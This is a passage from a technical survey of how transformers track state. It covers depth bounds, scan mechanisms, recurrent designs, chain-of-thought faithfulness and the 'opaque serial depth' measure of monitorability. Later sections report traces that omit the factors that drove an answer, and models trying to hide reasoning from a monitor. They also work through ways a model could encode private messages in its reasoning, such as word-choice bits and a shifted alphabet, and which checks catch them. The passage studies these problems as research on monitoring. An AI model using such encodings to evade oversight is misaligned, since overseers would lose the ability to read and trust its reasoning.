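Liu and colleagues' logarithmic construction has different weights for each sequence length. It also needs special position encodings and omits residual connections, which in a standard transformer add each layer's output to its input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, remove these assumptions with a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers about log₂ n times for n updates, using the same weights for every n. Because every layer adds its output to a shared vector, temporary values left over from one repetition could corrupt the next, so the network clears them after use. To send information between the right positions, it uses a seven-layer routine that divides small whole numbers and finds remainders.

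Unrolling the loop a fixed number of times gives an ordinary transformer, so Merrill and Sabharwal can use the theorem to calculate the input length that a given depth can handle. With 32 layers, a common depth for models with about seven billion parameters, a transformer can recognize any regular language on inputs of up to 107 tokens. With 80 layers, as in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the limit is about 440,000 tokens. The limit doubles with every four added layers.

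These figures describe networks that could exist, not what Llama 3.1 has learned. The proof also assumes saturated attention, as the 2023 construction did. Merrill and Sabharwal tested the prediction by training transformers on hard regular languages, and the depth they needed also grew with the logarithm of the length.

Adding depth compares well with adding width or written tokens. Under standard conjectures, a model of fixed depth would need either a width that grows faster than any polynomial in n or a number of written tokens that grows faster than log n. Layers and tokens can't be compared one for one, because each written token takes a full pass through the network, while a layer is only part of one. However, a user can let an existing model write more tokens but can't add layers to it unless its developers designed it to loop.

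### What trained networks do with a hundred reorderings

Li, Guo and Andreas looked inside trained models to see which method they use. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on general text, and repeated the training with other model sizes, with GPT-2 and with randomly initialized networks. They generated a million sequences of 100 reorderings each for three objects and for five, and kept a tenth for analysis. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the models had to give the state after every reordering without writing anything in between.

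One of their tests was activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They took two sequences that differed only in the first reordering. While the model processed the second sequence, they replaced its internal values at the first t positions of one layer with those from the first sequence. If the answer changed to the first sequence's answer, the copied values must have carried the relevant information.

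If a model uses the scan on eight swaps, the information about the first swap that reaches the final answer starts at position 1 and moves to position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 8 after three. The number of positions to replace in this test therefore doubles with every layer. If the model applied one swap per layer instead, the information would move only one position each time.

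Some models showed the doubling pattern of the scan. Others showed a mixed pattern. Li, Guo and Andreas explain it with a second mechanism, in which the early layers work out the parity of the final ordering and a scan then finds the rest. For five cups, parity rules out half of the 120 orderings. Patching the middle layers of these models with activations from a sequence of different parity produced answers with the wrong parity, as this explanation predicts.

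Further evidence came from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a model's internal values. In both kinds of model, the share of states that a probe could read rose roughly exponentially with depth, which fits a scan, where each layer doubles the length of sequence the model has solved. In models with the second mechanism, a probe could read the parity much earlier than the full state. These models also had attention heads that picked out the odd reorderings, whose count determines the parity. Li, Guo and Andreas found no such heads in the models that used only a scan.

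They found no sign of step-by-step simulation or of the constant-depth method for three objects, which a transformer could in theory use. They caution that a scan-like pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a scan, and that the real computation is probably more complicated.

Models using either mechanism were almost perfect on sequences of up to about 100 reorderings, the length used in training, and then their accuracy fell steeply. Those that used only a scan generally stayed accurate on longer sequences, and their accuracy on parity and on the full state fell below 98% at the same length. In the other models, accuracy on the full state fell before accuracy on parity. Li, Guo and Andreas suspect that the part of the computation that combines everything except parity relies on fragile memorized rules.

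Chance strongly influenced which mechanism a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly, and sometimes changing only the order of the training data changed the outcome. Pythia models tended to learn the pure scan if they had been pretrained and the parity mechanism if not. Their size made little difference. Training a model on parity first pushed it toward the parity mechanism.

### Four levels of difficulty

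Tracking the five cups is as hard as tracking a finite state can be, but much of the tracking in programs and stories is easier. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides finite tracking tasks into four levels, based on what updates may do to a program's variables. Each level includes the ones above it in the table.

| Level | Example of an update | What the level adds |
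|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | let x = 4 | A value that the program writes once and never changes |
| Aperiodic | x = 4, later x = 2 | A value that the program can overwrite |
| Soluble | x = x + 5, with wraparound | A counter |
| General finite | (x, y) = (y, x) | Groups such as A5, which don't break down into counters |

The names come from algebra. A monoid is r-trivial if the system can never return to a state it has left. It is aperiodic if repeating any update eventually has no further effect, so that xᵏ = xᵏ⁺¹ for some k. Setting a variable to 2 meets this condition because doing it twice is the same as doing it once, but flipping a light switch does not, because every flip changes its state. Swapping the same two variables repeatedly is no harder to track than the light switch, and swaps generate a non-soluble group only when there are at least five variables.

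The main theorem about transformers concerns averaging hard attention, also called saturated attention. For every soluble monoid, a transformer with this attention and logarithmic precision can solve the word problem in a direct answer. The proof builds a one-layer module for overwritable memory and an eight-layer module for each counter, then stacks them in the order given by the Krohn–Rhodes theorem. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the limit on direct answers rules out every non-soluble case, so these transformers can track exactly the soluble tasks without writing. Liu and colleagues had proved a similar result for networks whose weights could change with the sequence length, whereas here one network handles all lengths.

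Real transformers use softmax attention, for which the known results are weaker. If every number has a fixed precision, then under the standard analysis they can handle only r-trivial tasks. With higher precision inside the attention sum, they can handle some aperiodic tasks but not all. What they can do with logarithmic precision throughout is still an open question. The claim that counters and overwritten variables never need written steps therefore depends on idealized attention. Transformers trained from scratch on these tasks also lost accuracy on sequences much longer than those in training.

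It also remains unclear how much real tracking is easy. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* examines short Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and counts the steps in each function at which changing a variable could alter the output. The count tends to be high for counters and swaps and low for plain assignments. The functions formed two groups, one with very low counts and one with very high counts, so ordinary code seems to contain plenty of each kind.

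### A state assembled when someone asks

The models in these experiments learned to track states from artificial sequences, but Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B without further training. The models read English sentences that placed objects in seven boxes, followed by instructions to put, remove or move them, and then had to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Tang and colleagues wanted to know whether a model updates the contents of every box as it reads, or works out the contents of one box when asked about it.

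If the model tracked every box as it read, a probe trained on its internal values at the last word of the question should be able to find the box that holds any given object. In CodeLlama-13B, such probes were right less than 30% of the time for the objects in the text, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes that only classified whether an object was in the box the question asked about reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model seems to gather the information it needs once the question identifies the box. A probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so these results don't prove that the model wasn't tracking every box.

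The model didn't seem to replay the instructions through its layers either. If it did, earlier contents of the box should appear in earlier layers and later contents in deeper ones, but Tang and colleagues found no such order. They suggest that their results differ from those of Li, Guo and Andreas because the box instructions name the objects. "Remove the jar from Box 2" identifies the object to remove, while the objects moved by "swap positions 2 and 3" depend on the current order. Of the four levels, the box instructions resemble assignments by value, so the model can often answer by retrieving the right sentences.

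The retrieval used a crude rule for removals, in which the model marked an object as removed without tying the mark to a particular box. This rule gives correct answers in the original test because each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues designed 300 examples for each of three situations where the rule should fail, and measured how often the models wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
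|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark from the models' internal values brought the missing object back in 66% of the failures of the first kind for the smaller model and 59% for the larger one, which shows that the mark helped cause the errors. A model may also score well on a tracking test without tracking anything, since the rule happened to fit the test.

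Tang and colleagues also found a mark tied to the correct box, but it weakened as the list of instructions grew, and the models didn't use it. They suggest that a chain of thought helps with such tasks partly because it splits the tracking into shorter stretches, over which the mark fades less, but they did not test this.

### Carrying the state inside the network

Mozer and colleagues agree that transformers need a way around the depth limit, but consider chain of thought wasteful because it uses context and computation on details that people track without effort. A reader of a novel, for example, doesn't have to keep restating how two characters are related. Mozer and colleagues would instead add recurrence to the network, so that the output of a deep layer at one token goes directly into a shallow layer at the next.

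In an example from Mozer and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash read that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. It first gave advice on footwear for a river bank, then said that Fred was very likely to find an ATM there. Mozer and colleagues attribute such errors to states drifting into higher layers. The model may settle on a meaning for "bank" only in a middle layer, where the lower layers cannot access it.

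Mozer and colleagues don't think looped transformers solve this, because the drift continues when a model applies updates one at a time, however many layers the loop adds. The scan avoids the drift for finite automata, but they want networks that can apply any update rule for any length of time. They argue that this requires running the recurrence step by step during training, which gives up the main practical advantage of transformers, processing all the tokens of a training text in parallel. To keep most of the training parallel, they suggest training an ordinary transformer first and adding recurrence late.

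Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent design that avoids much of this cost. It stores its state in a matrix S, which it updates at each token:

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Here k is a vector of length 1 that selects a place in memory, v is the content to write there, β sets how strongly to replace the old content, and α controls how much the whole memory fades. Suppose each row of S holds one of the five cups, and α is 1. If k selects row 3 and β is 1, the update replaces the contents of row 3 with v. If k is (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2, β is 2 and v is zero, the update swaps the cups in rows 1 and 2. Because each update is linear, the network can combine updates in groups, so the associative scan applies and training can run in parallel.

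The swap needs β to exceed 1. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Gated DeltaNet can track every finite automaton at fixed precision, including the one for the five cups, if β may go up to 2. If β stays between 0 and 1, it can still handle every aperiodic task and some that involve counting. The new construction for this range exploits rounding, so it doesn't contradict an earlier proof that ruled out parity under exact arithmetic.

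*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinking States, a method that combines recurrence with text. The model reads the input in short chunks. After each chunk, a small added module takes the values from a deep layer and writes a brief thought in words, such as "tails". Another module compresses the thought into fixed-size vectors, which the model adds to the next chunk near the bottom of the network. The thoughts never enter the context, so they don't lengthen it. Because the training data supplies the correct thoughts in advance, the model can process all chunks in parallel during training.

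Amos and colleagues compared this with a chain of thought on two tracking tasks, using a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. One task was to follow a coin through possible flips, and the other to follow variables through updates such as "a = a + b". They trained each model on sequences with up to 10, 20 or 40 updates until it made no errors at those lengths, and then tested it on sequences of up to 100.

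| Task | Longest training sequence | No written steps | Chain of thought | Thinking States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 10 | 54.7% | 12.4% | 98.4% |
| Coin | 20 | 57.5% | 38.1% | 99.0% |
| Coin | 40 | 59.6% | 64.4% | 100% |
| Variables | 10 | 2.2% | 6.8% | 33.8% |
| Variables | 20 | 2.2% | 35.5% | 87.2% |
| Variables | 40 | 2.2% | 87.8% | 97.7% |

Thinking States did better in every row, but the coin results may exaggerate its advantage in tracking. Guessing heads or tails would be right about half the time, so a score of 12.4% suggests that the model with a chain of thought often gave no usable answer. Producing a longer trace than it had seen in training may have given it more trouble than keeping track of the coin.

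On other problems, the written chain was at least as accurate as Thinking States. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 60.5% of simple math word problems with a chain of thought, 42.2% with Thinking States and 34.1% when it answered directly. Thinking States was 2.66 times as fast as the chain. On questions that require combining two facts, the chain and Thinking States were equally accurate, and Thinking States was about 20% faster.

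Part of the gap in mathematics arose because the model had to reason before it had read the question. In one problem, it correctly calculated the number of empty apartments in a building, but the question, in the last sentence, was how many there were per floor. Putting the question first raised accuracy from 42.2% to 48.7%, even though the model had never seen problems in that format. A model that writes its steps after reading the whole problem avoids this difficulty, as does one that assembles the state when it reads the question.

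A written chain works with existing transformers. Developers don't have to add modules, change the recurrence or give up parallel training, and they can lengthen the computation by letting the model write more. Mozer and colleagues themselves accept that a chain of thought lets a transformer do more than it otherwise could. People can also read the text. Amos and colleagues kept the thoughts in ordinary language partly for this reason, and by reading them found that the model had worked out the wrong quantity. The matrix inside a Gated DeltaNet can't be read this way, so finding a similar mistake there would take probes or patching.

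## The case that written tokens carry state without explaining it

Amos and colleagues read traces to find out where a model went wrong, which works only if the words mean the same to the model as to the reader. Levy and colleagues argue that nothing guarantees this. They observe that the tokens written before an answer help to produce it, and that people can sometimes read them as a valid series of steps, but that those steps are not a faithful account of the computation. They explain all three observations by treating the tokens as the state of a process that runs over many forward passes. The state has to contain what the next pass needs, but not a record of how the last pass produced it.

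### What passes from one forward pass to the next

In the rule Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), the text so far, Sₖ, is the only input to M that changes between passes. Models usually sample the next token at random, but Levy and colleagues count the random seed as part of the call, so the same call always gives the same result.

This rule holds even though the software that runs language models saves vectors from each pass in a key-value cache. Attention uses the keys to score earlier tokens and the values to collect information from them. Both depend only on the text up to their position and on the model's fixed weights. If someone deleted the cache just after the model wrote BCADE, the next pass would rebuild the same vectors from the swaps and the written orderings.

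Internal values at earlier positions can still contain partial results that don't appear in any written token, and later positions can read them. But no result inside the network can reach a lower layer unless the model writes it down.

### Results without the method

Levy and colleagues illustrate their view with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in many counting problems. It starts with C₀ = 1, and each later number combines all the earlier ones:

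Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

A simple program takes the place of the model. On each pass it reads the numbers written so far, computes the next one and appends it. After five passes the text holds 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, and the sixth pass computes

1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1 = 42

The program needs the earlier numbers to reach 42, yet few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of 42. The text doesn't show the program computing five products and adding them. A reader can't infer these steps either, because other methods produce the same sequence. For example, multiplying the last number by 2(2n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 3 when n is 5, also gives 3 × 14 = 42.

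Readers therefore can't assume that a trace is complete. A program could compute two Catalan numbers per pass and write only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. Levy and colleagues also warn against assuming that the model uses the symbols the way a reader would. A program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, then subtract 10 from the last number to report 42.

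A model tracking the cups could do the same things. It could apply two swaps per pass and write only every second ordering. It could also replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, and E with A, so that it writes BACDE as CBDEA. A reader would take this for an error, but a model that decoded the letters consistently would still track the cups correctly.

A trace leaves out more when more computation happens between one written value and the next. Going from BACDE to BCADE requires looking up one entry in the table for δ, which the reader can also do, while going from 14 to 42 requires summing five products. The example shows only what a process could do, so the claim that language models behave this way needs evidence from language models.

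### Traces that leave out what moved the answer

Levy and colleagues cite several studies, the earliest by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, in which traces omitted factors that had affected the answer. Suppose a prompt about the cups includes the remark "I think the row ends as CBADE". A model could copy that ordering and write three plausible steps leading to it without mentioning the remark. In another cited study, Skaf and colleagues found in a controlled setting that models could appear to follow the goals set for them while leaving the unwanted topics out of their traces.

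*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) cites work in which researchers could sometimes decode a model's answer before its reasoning began. In those cases, the written reasoning may justify the answer instead of producing it.

A trace that omits steps is incomplete, but the steps it includes may still be accurate, and the model may still depend on them. Omissions are also most likely to go unnoticed when the model can reach its answer without the trace. A model that can't follow a hundred swaps in one pass, and has no hint in the prompt, is much less able to reach its answer by steps other than the ones it writes.

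### Training on traces from other problems

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether a trace has to be about the problem. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of a search by the standard algorithm A*, and a correct path. A* keeps an open list of cells it may visit next and a closed list of cells it has visited. It repeatedly closes the most promising open cell and adds that cell's neighbors to the open list. The trace thus tracks state, because the two lists are the state and each operation updates them. A program can replay the trace and reject it if it contains an invalid step, such as closing a cell that isn't on the open list.

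For a second training set, Valmeekam and colleagues gave each maze the trace of a different maze but kept the correct path. Each set had 500,000 examples. The table shows results on new mazes from the same generator, which produces mazes without loops.

| Training data | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | No traces |
| Paths with their own traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
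| Paths with traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

On cave-like mazes with loops, models trained on such mazes found 89.1% of paths with irrelevant traces and 56.2% with correct ones.

Even models trained only on correct traces did not always write valid ones. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new problems needing traces of that length, 67.8% of its paths were correct, and 87.9% of those correct paths came with a valid trace. On problems needing 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, these shares fell to 16.2% and 51.8%.

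Reinforcement learning on the answer can improve accuracy while making correct answers less likely to come with a valid trace. In the cave-maze model trained on correct traces, it raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the model for mazes without loops, however, the share of correct paths with a valid trace stayed near 98%.

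These experiments refute the idea that a trace can help only if its steps are true. They are weaker evidence that tokens carry a hidden state. A trace from another maze contains no information about the current one, so training on such traces shouldn't teach a model to record anything about the maze in the trace or to use the trace when it writes the path. The simplest reading is that these tokens don't encode the state of the maze in any form, which fits *State over Tokens* no better than it fits the idea that the trace is an explanation. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) suggests that the meaning of steps may matter less than the computing time they provide. Valmeekam and colleagues point instead to consistency, because accuracy fell when some irrelevant traces were mixed into correct ones and recovered once most of the traces were irrelevant.

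The maze task lets the model record its state in the answer as well as in the trace, because it writes the path one move at a time and the moves so far determine the current cell. A model asked for the final order of the cups writes only that order, so if its trace is irrelevant, no other text holds the intermediate states.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar test by fine-tuning two small pretrained language models on three sets of questions about a given text. Each trace named the type of question and the facts needed to answer it, and a program could check both. The incorrect traces gave a wrong type and wrong facts, followed by the right answer.

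| Questions | Model | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping events in a person's life | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Overlapping events in a person's life | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Web searches | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Web searches | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Short reasoning exercises | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
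| Short reasoning exercises | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Incorrect traces beat correct ones in three of the six rows. But in five rows, training without any traces worked about as well as training with correct ones, or better. Most of these questions evidently don't need written steps, so it is not surprising that wrong steps often did little harm. The results are therefore weak evidence about tasks that a model fails unless it writes out the steps.

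In a second experiment, Bhambri and colleagues compared traces written by DeepSeek-R1 with the short, checkable ones. Fine-tuning on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in all but one of the models tested. But when separate groups of 25 people rated how well each kind of trace helped them understand the model's conclusion, R1's traces scored 3.31 out of 5 and the checkable ones scored 4.86.

### Opaque serial depth

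How much a reader can learn from a trace depends on how much work the model can do without it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this work as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations a system can carry out between one readable point and the next.

The exact definition of opaque serial depth treats the whole process as one large circuit, with a copy of the network for each token. It marks some nodes as interpretable, which in an ordinary transformer are the input tokens and every token the model writes. Each interpretable node is a function of earlier interpretable nodes, and its depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes this function. That circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, which rules out a giant table of answers. The system's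 opaque serial depth is the largest depth of any interpretable node.

Nobody knows an efficient way to find the shallowest circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on its depth from the network as built. An operation on one or two numbers counts as one step, and operations that run in parallel count as one step together. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, as in the associative scan.

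The small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies (1) and applies an activation function (1), for a depth of 2. The second multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies the activation function (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), for a depth of 3. The total depth is 9.

They apply the same rules to Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The 1B model has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers a window of 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four cover the whole text and have a depth of 181 each at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Reading a token in and producing the next one adds 48:

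22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

Doubling the text length adds only 8 to the depth of the 1B model, because length affects depth only through sums over tokens.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules for what counts as readable. The model must have learned to produce its tokens from human-understandable material such as text or code. Developers must not add tokens without a human-understandable meaning, or modify the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data. Anyone who knows the design and training plan can therefore calculate the depth before training starts. The paper also lets a single gate compute any function of two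 32-bit numbers. With this and some other reductions, its bound for Gemma 3 1B is only 1,954. Both figures describe the same model, so values are comparable only if they are calculated under the same rules.

For a standard transformer, their measure is roughly

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the vector at each position and S the length of the text. The brackets mean rounding up. No open-source model that reasons in ordinary text exceeded 17,000. One high value, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, comes largely from a repeated normalization step that adds about 12,200 to the depth. Each use of this step handles just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so Sheffield and colleagues regard the result as a flaw in the measure.

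Companies don't publish the designs of most leading models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computation graphs of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models. They consider greater depth a possible cause but say there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

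Designs that carry state inside the network can have far greater opaque serial depth. If a model feeds its final vector back into its first layer for 1,000 steps instead of writing tokens, its depth is 1,000 times that of one pass. Running the stack of layers k times per token multiplies the depth by k. Relatives of Gated DeltaNet, such as the one in the Kimi-K3 model, increase depth only moderately, because their updates can be combined in parallel. The recurrence that Mozer and colleagues want would remove the main structural reason to expect a long computation to leave a record in the text.

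### What has to pass through the text

When a task needs a longer chain of operations than a standard transformer can perform in one pass, the model must write some intermediate result into the text. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model may ignore what it has written. But then it must be able to recompute whatever it needs, and it can't do this at every step of a task too long for one pass. A trace unrelated to the problem would therefore not be enough, contrary to the strongest conclusion one might draw from the maze experiments. The text may still be illegible, since the required result could be a stream of bits from logic gates, as in Li and colleagues' construction.

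The depth bounds for real models don't show that tracking the five cups requires writing at any practical length. One of the 120 rearrangements fits in 7 bits, so under Sheffield and colleagues' rules a single gate can combine two of them. A scan of a million swaps then has a depth of 20, far below the bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B. The bound is an upper limit on what a pass might do, and a trained network will use its layers much less efficiently. The bound can prove writing necessary only for tasks with no shallow solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give planning under uncertainty as an example, although this too rests on an unproven conjecture.

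For the cups, only tests in which a particular model fails without written steps can show that the steps are necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe other researchers' experiments of this kind, on tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought. The researchers looked for prompts that would let a model hide certain reasoning from a monitor and still succeed, but the models struggled to do so. In those tests, at least, a monitor could use the text that the model needed.

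### How much room a checkable state leaves for private codes

Suppose the model may write only orderings, one per swap, and a program replays the swaps and compares every line. The swaps then determine every token of a trace that passes, so the model has no choices in which to hide a message. Ordinary prose leaves many such choices. For example, if each step could begin with either "now" or "next", seven steps would be enough to encode any ordering of the cups, since seven two-way choices give 128 combinations. A checkable state therefore limits a model's ability to write in a private code only if the format is strict and someone runs the check.

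The check also has to compare the trace with the true states, not just each line with the one before. Under the shifted alphabet, the trace ABCDE, BACDE, BCADE, CBADE becomes BCDEA, CBDEA, CDBEA, DCBEA. Every line still follows from the last by the correct swap, because each swap is defined by position, not by letter. A program that checked only the transitions would accept the whole trace. To detect the shift, it would have to compare a line with the real order of the cups, such as ABCDE at the start.

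A trace that passes the full check could still be unfaithful. The check rules out a message hidden in the choice of tokens, but the model may still have produced those tokens through computation that the trace doesn't show.

When a trace fails the check, the model may have made an error or used a code. Either could explain the invalid traces that became more common under reinforcement learning in the maze experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a further test, which replaces the text with a paraphrase that means the same thing to people. If accuracy falls, the model may have depended on something other than that meaning. Unfamiliar wording can also lower accuracy, so the test works better after a little training on paraphrased text. Sheffield and colleagues cite an experiment from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, in which training a base model on paraphrased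 traces gave about the same performance as training it on the originals.

Paraphrasing would not expose the shifted alphabet, because a paraphrase of CBDEA still lists the same five letters in the same order, and a model that knew the code could still decode them. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle give ordinary meanings a consistent second sense, but they doubt that training would often find such an elaborate system. For the cups, replaying the swaps reveals such a code immediately. Most reasoning has no true state to compare with, so the argument against private codes there depends more on how models learn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that models first learn to predict human writing, so they start out using words in their ordinary senses. The researchers expect that much more reinforcement learning could weaken this tendency.

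Levy and colleagues leave open whether one text can serve as both a good state and a good explanation. The best state for the next pass might be redundant or unreadable, and a clear narrative might lack something the computation needs. In the cups example, these two requirements hardly conflict. Besides the next swap, the ordering BACDE is all that the next pass needs and all that a reader needs to check the next line.

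## How many steps must be written and kept

The construction for the five cups writes one ordering per swap, but that doesn't prove a model needs so many. The theorems about trace length show that a number of tokens that grows like log n is too few, unless TC0 equals NC1, and that a number proportional to n is enough, but they don't settle the lengths in between. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, settle the question for one idealized kind of attention, where the trace has to grow in proportion to the input's length even to track a light switch.

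### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function f at an input x, written s(f, x), is the number of single bits whose change would alter the answer. Average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs of length N:

as(f) = (1/2ᴺ) · Σₓ s(f, x)

Ten bits can record whether someone flipped a switch at each of ten steps. Changing any one bit changes their parity, so parity has a sensitivity of 10 at every input. Whether all ten bits are 1 also depends on every bit, but changing one bit changes the answer only if the other nine are all 1. The average sensitivity of this function is 20/1024, or about 0.02.

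Sensitivity separates easy tracking from hard tracking. In the benchmark from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, the median share of sensitive steps is 8% for programs that only assign fixed values, 76% for programs with counters and 75% for programs with swaps.

Transformers have trouble learning sensitive functions. Amiri and colleagues rely here on Hahn and Rofin's 2024 result that when a function's average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, the weights that compute it lie in a very sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the error. Training rarely finds such weights for long inputs. Written steps avoid the problem because each new parity depends on only two tokens, the previous parity and the next bit.

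Multiplication is a useful check because the middle digits of a product are far more sensitive to changes in the input than the outer digits. Amiri and colleagues trained a small transformer to multiply 12-digit binary numbers without written steps. It was less accurate on the middle digits, even when it predicted the first and last digits perfectly.

### Why hard attention needs a linear trace

In unique hard attention, each head puts all its weight on the single position with the highest score and copies information from there. All the bits together determine which position that is, so a head's output can depend on every bit even though it copies from only one position. For example, one head can answer "are all the bits 1?" by looking for a 0. Showing that parity needs a long trace therefore takes more than observing that every bit matters and a head copies from only one position.

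Amiri and colleagues prove a general theorem. Suppose a hard-attention transformer computes f with a trace that grows more slowly than the input. Then, for long enough inputs, someone could fix a small fraction of the bits, say 10%, in such a way that the other 90% no longer affect the answer. The proof fixes bits in stages:

1. Fix some of the input so that every value the network computes while reading it depends on at most c of the remaining bits. The number c depends on the network's layers and heads, but not on the length of the input.
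2. Consider one head during the pass that writes the first token. Find the highest score that any setting of the free bits could produce, and fix the bits that produce it, at most c of them. The head now attends to that position whatever the other bits are.
3. Do the same for all H heads in each of the L layers. This fixes at most c·H·L bits and determines the written token.
4. Repeat for every token in the trace. A trace of T tokens uses up at most c·H·L·T bits.

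If T grows more slowly than the input length, most of the input bits are still free at the end, even though the whole trace and the answer are already determined. This is impossible for parity, because flipping a single free bit changes the answer. So the trace must grow at least in proportion to the input length.

The result does not depend on any conjecture about TC0 and NC1. It holds even if the network is different for every input length, its width and precision are unlimited, and the vocabulary of the trace grows, so packing more information into each token doesn't help.

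For a task with finitely many states, a hard-attention transformer needs no trace if the task is in AC0, and a trace of linear length otherwise. Tracking the five cups requires a linear trace because it includes tracking parity.

The theorem doesn't determine how many updates each written state can cover. The constant c grows very quickly with the number of layers, so for a deep network the bound rules out only traces that are far shorter than the input.

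### Skipping steps

Amiri and colleagues tested how many steps a trained model can skip by training two-layer, two-head transformers with softmax attention on parity. They trained a separate model for each length up to 500 bits. The full trace gave the parity after every bit. Shorter traces kept only every k-th parity, so the model had to process k bits between written tokens. Training succeeded at all lengths as long as k was no more than about 3, which for 500 bits means a trace of about 167 tokens.

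A model with more layers should be able to skip more steps between the orderings it writes. The associative scan combines eight swaps in three rounds, so a model with enough layers could write one ordering for every eight swaps. With a fixed number of layers, though, skipping steps only shortens the trace by a constant factor.

Other kinds of attention could in theory do slightly better. In Li and colleagues' circuit model, each token can carry the result of any TC0 computation. A circuit of polynomial size can store the combined effect of every possible sequence of about log n swaps, so the trace needs only about n/log n orderings. This isn't practical for long sequences. For 64,000 swaps, log₂ n is about 16, and a table of all sequences of 16 swaps has 10¹⁶ entries.

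Amiri and colleagues also asked two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, for the parity of random strings of 10 to 70 bits. The length of the traces that led to correct answers grew at least linearly with the number of bits. R1 copied every bit, counted the ones and checked whether the count was even. This fits the theorem but only weakly supports it, since nothing in the prompt encouraged the models to write as little as possible.

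### Parity with no written steps

Several papers describe transformers that compute parity for inputs of any length without writing intermediate steps. These transformers don't contradict the linear bound, because their attention heads can average over many positions. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes one with two layers. If a switch has flipped at 7 of 10 steps, the first layer averages the bits and gets 0.7, which a head limited to one position could not do. The second layer uses this number to test whether position 7 is odd or even.

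This early construction needed position encodings that depend on the length of the whole input, and later ones made other unusual assumptions. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a construction that avoids these requirements but uses extra layers.

| Construction | Layers | Unusual assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak, 2022 | 2 | Position encodings depend on the total length |
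| Kozachinskiy and Steifer, *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) | 3 | Every position sees the whole input, and the position encodings may grow at any rate |
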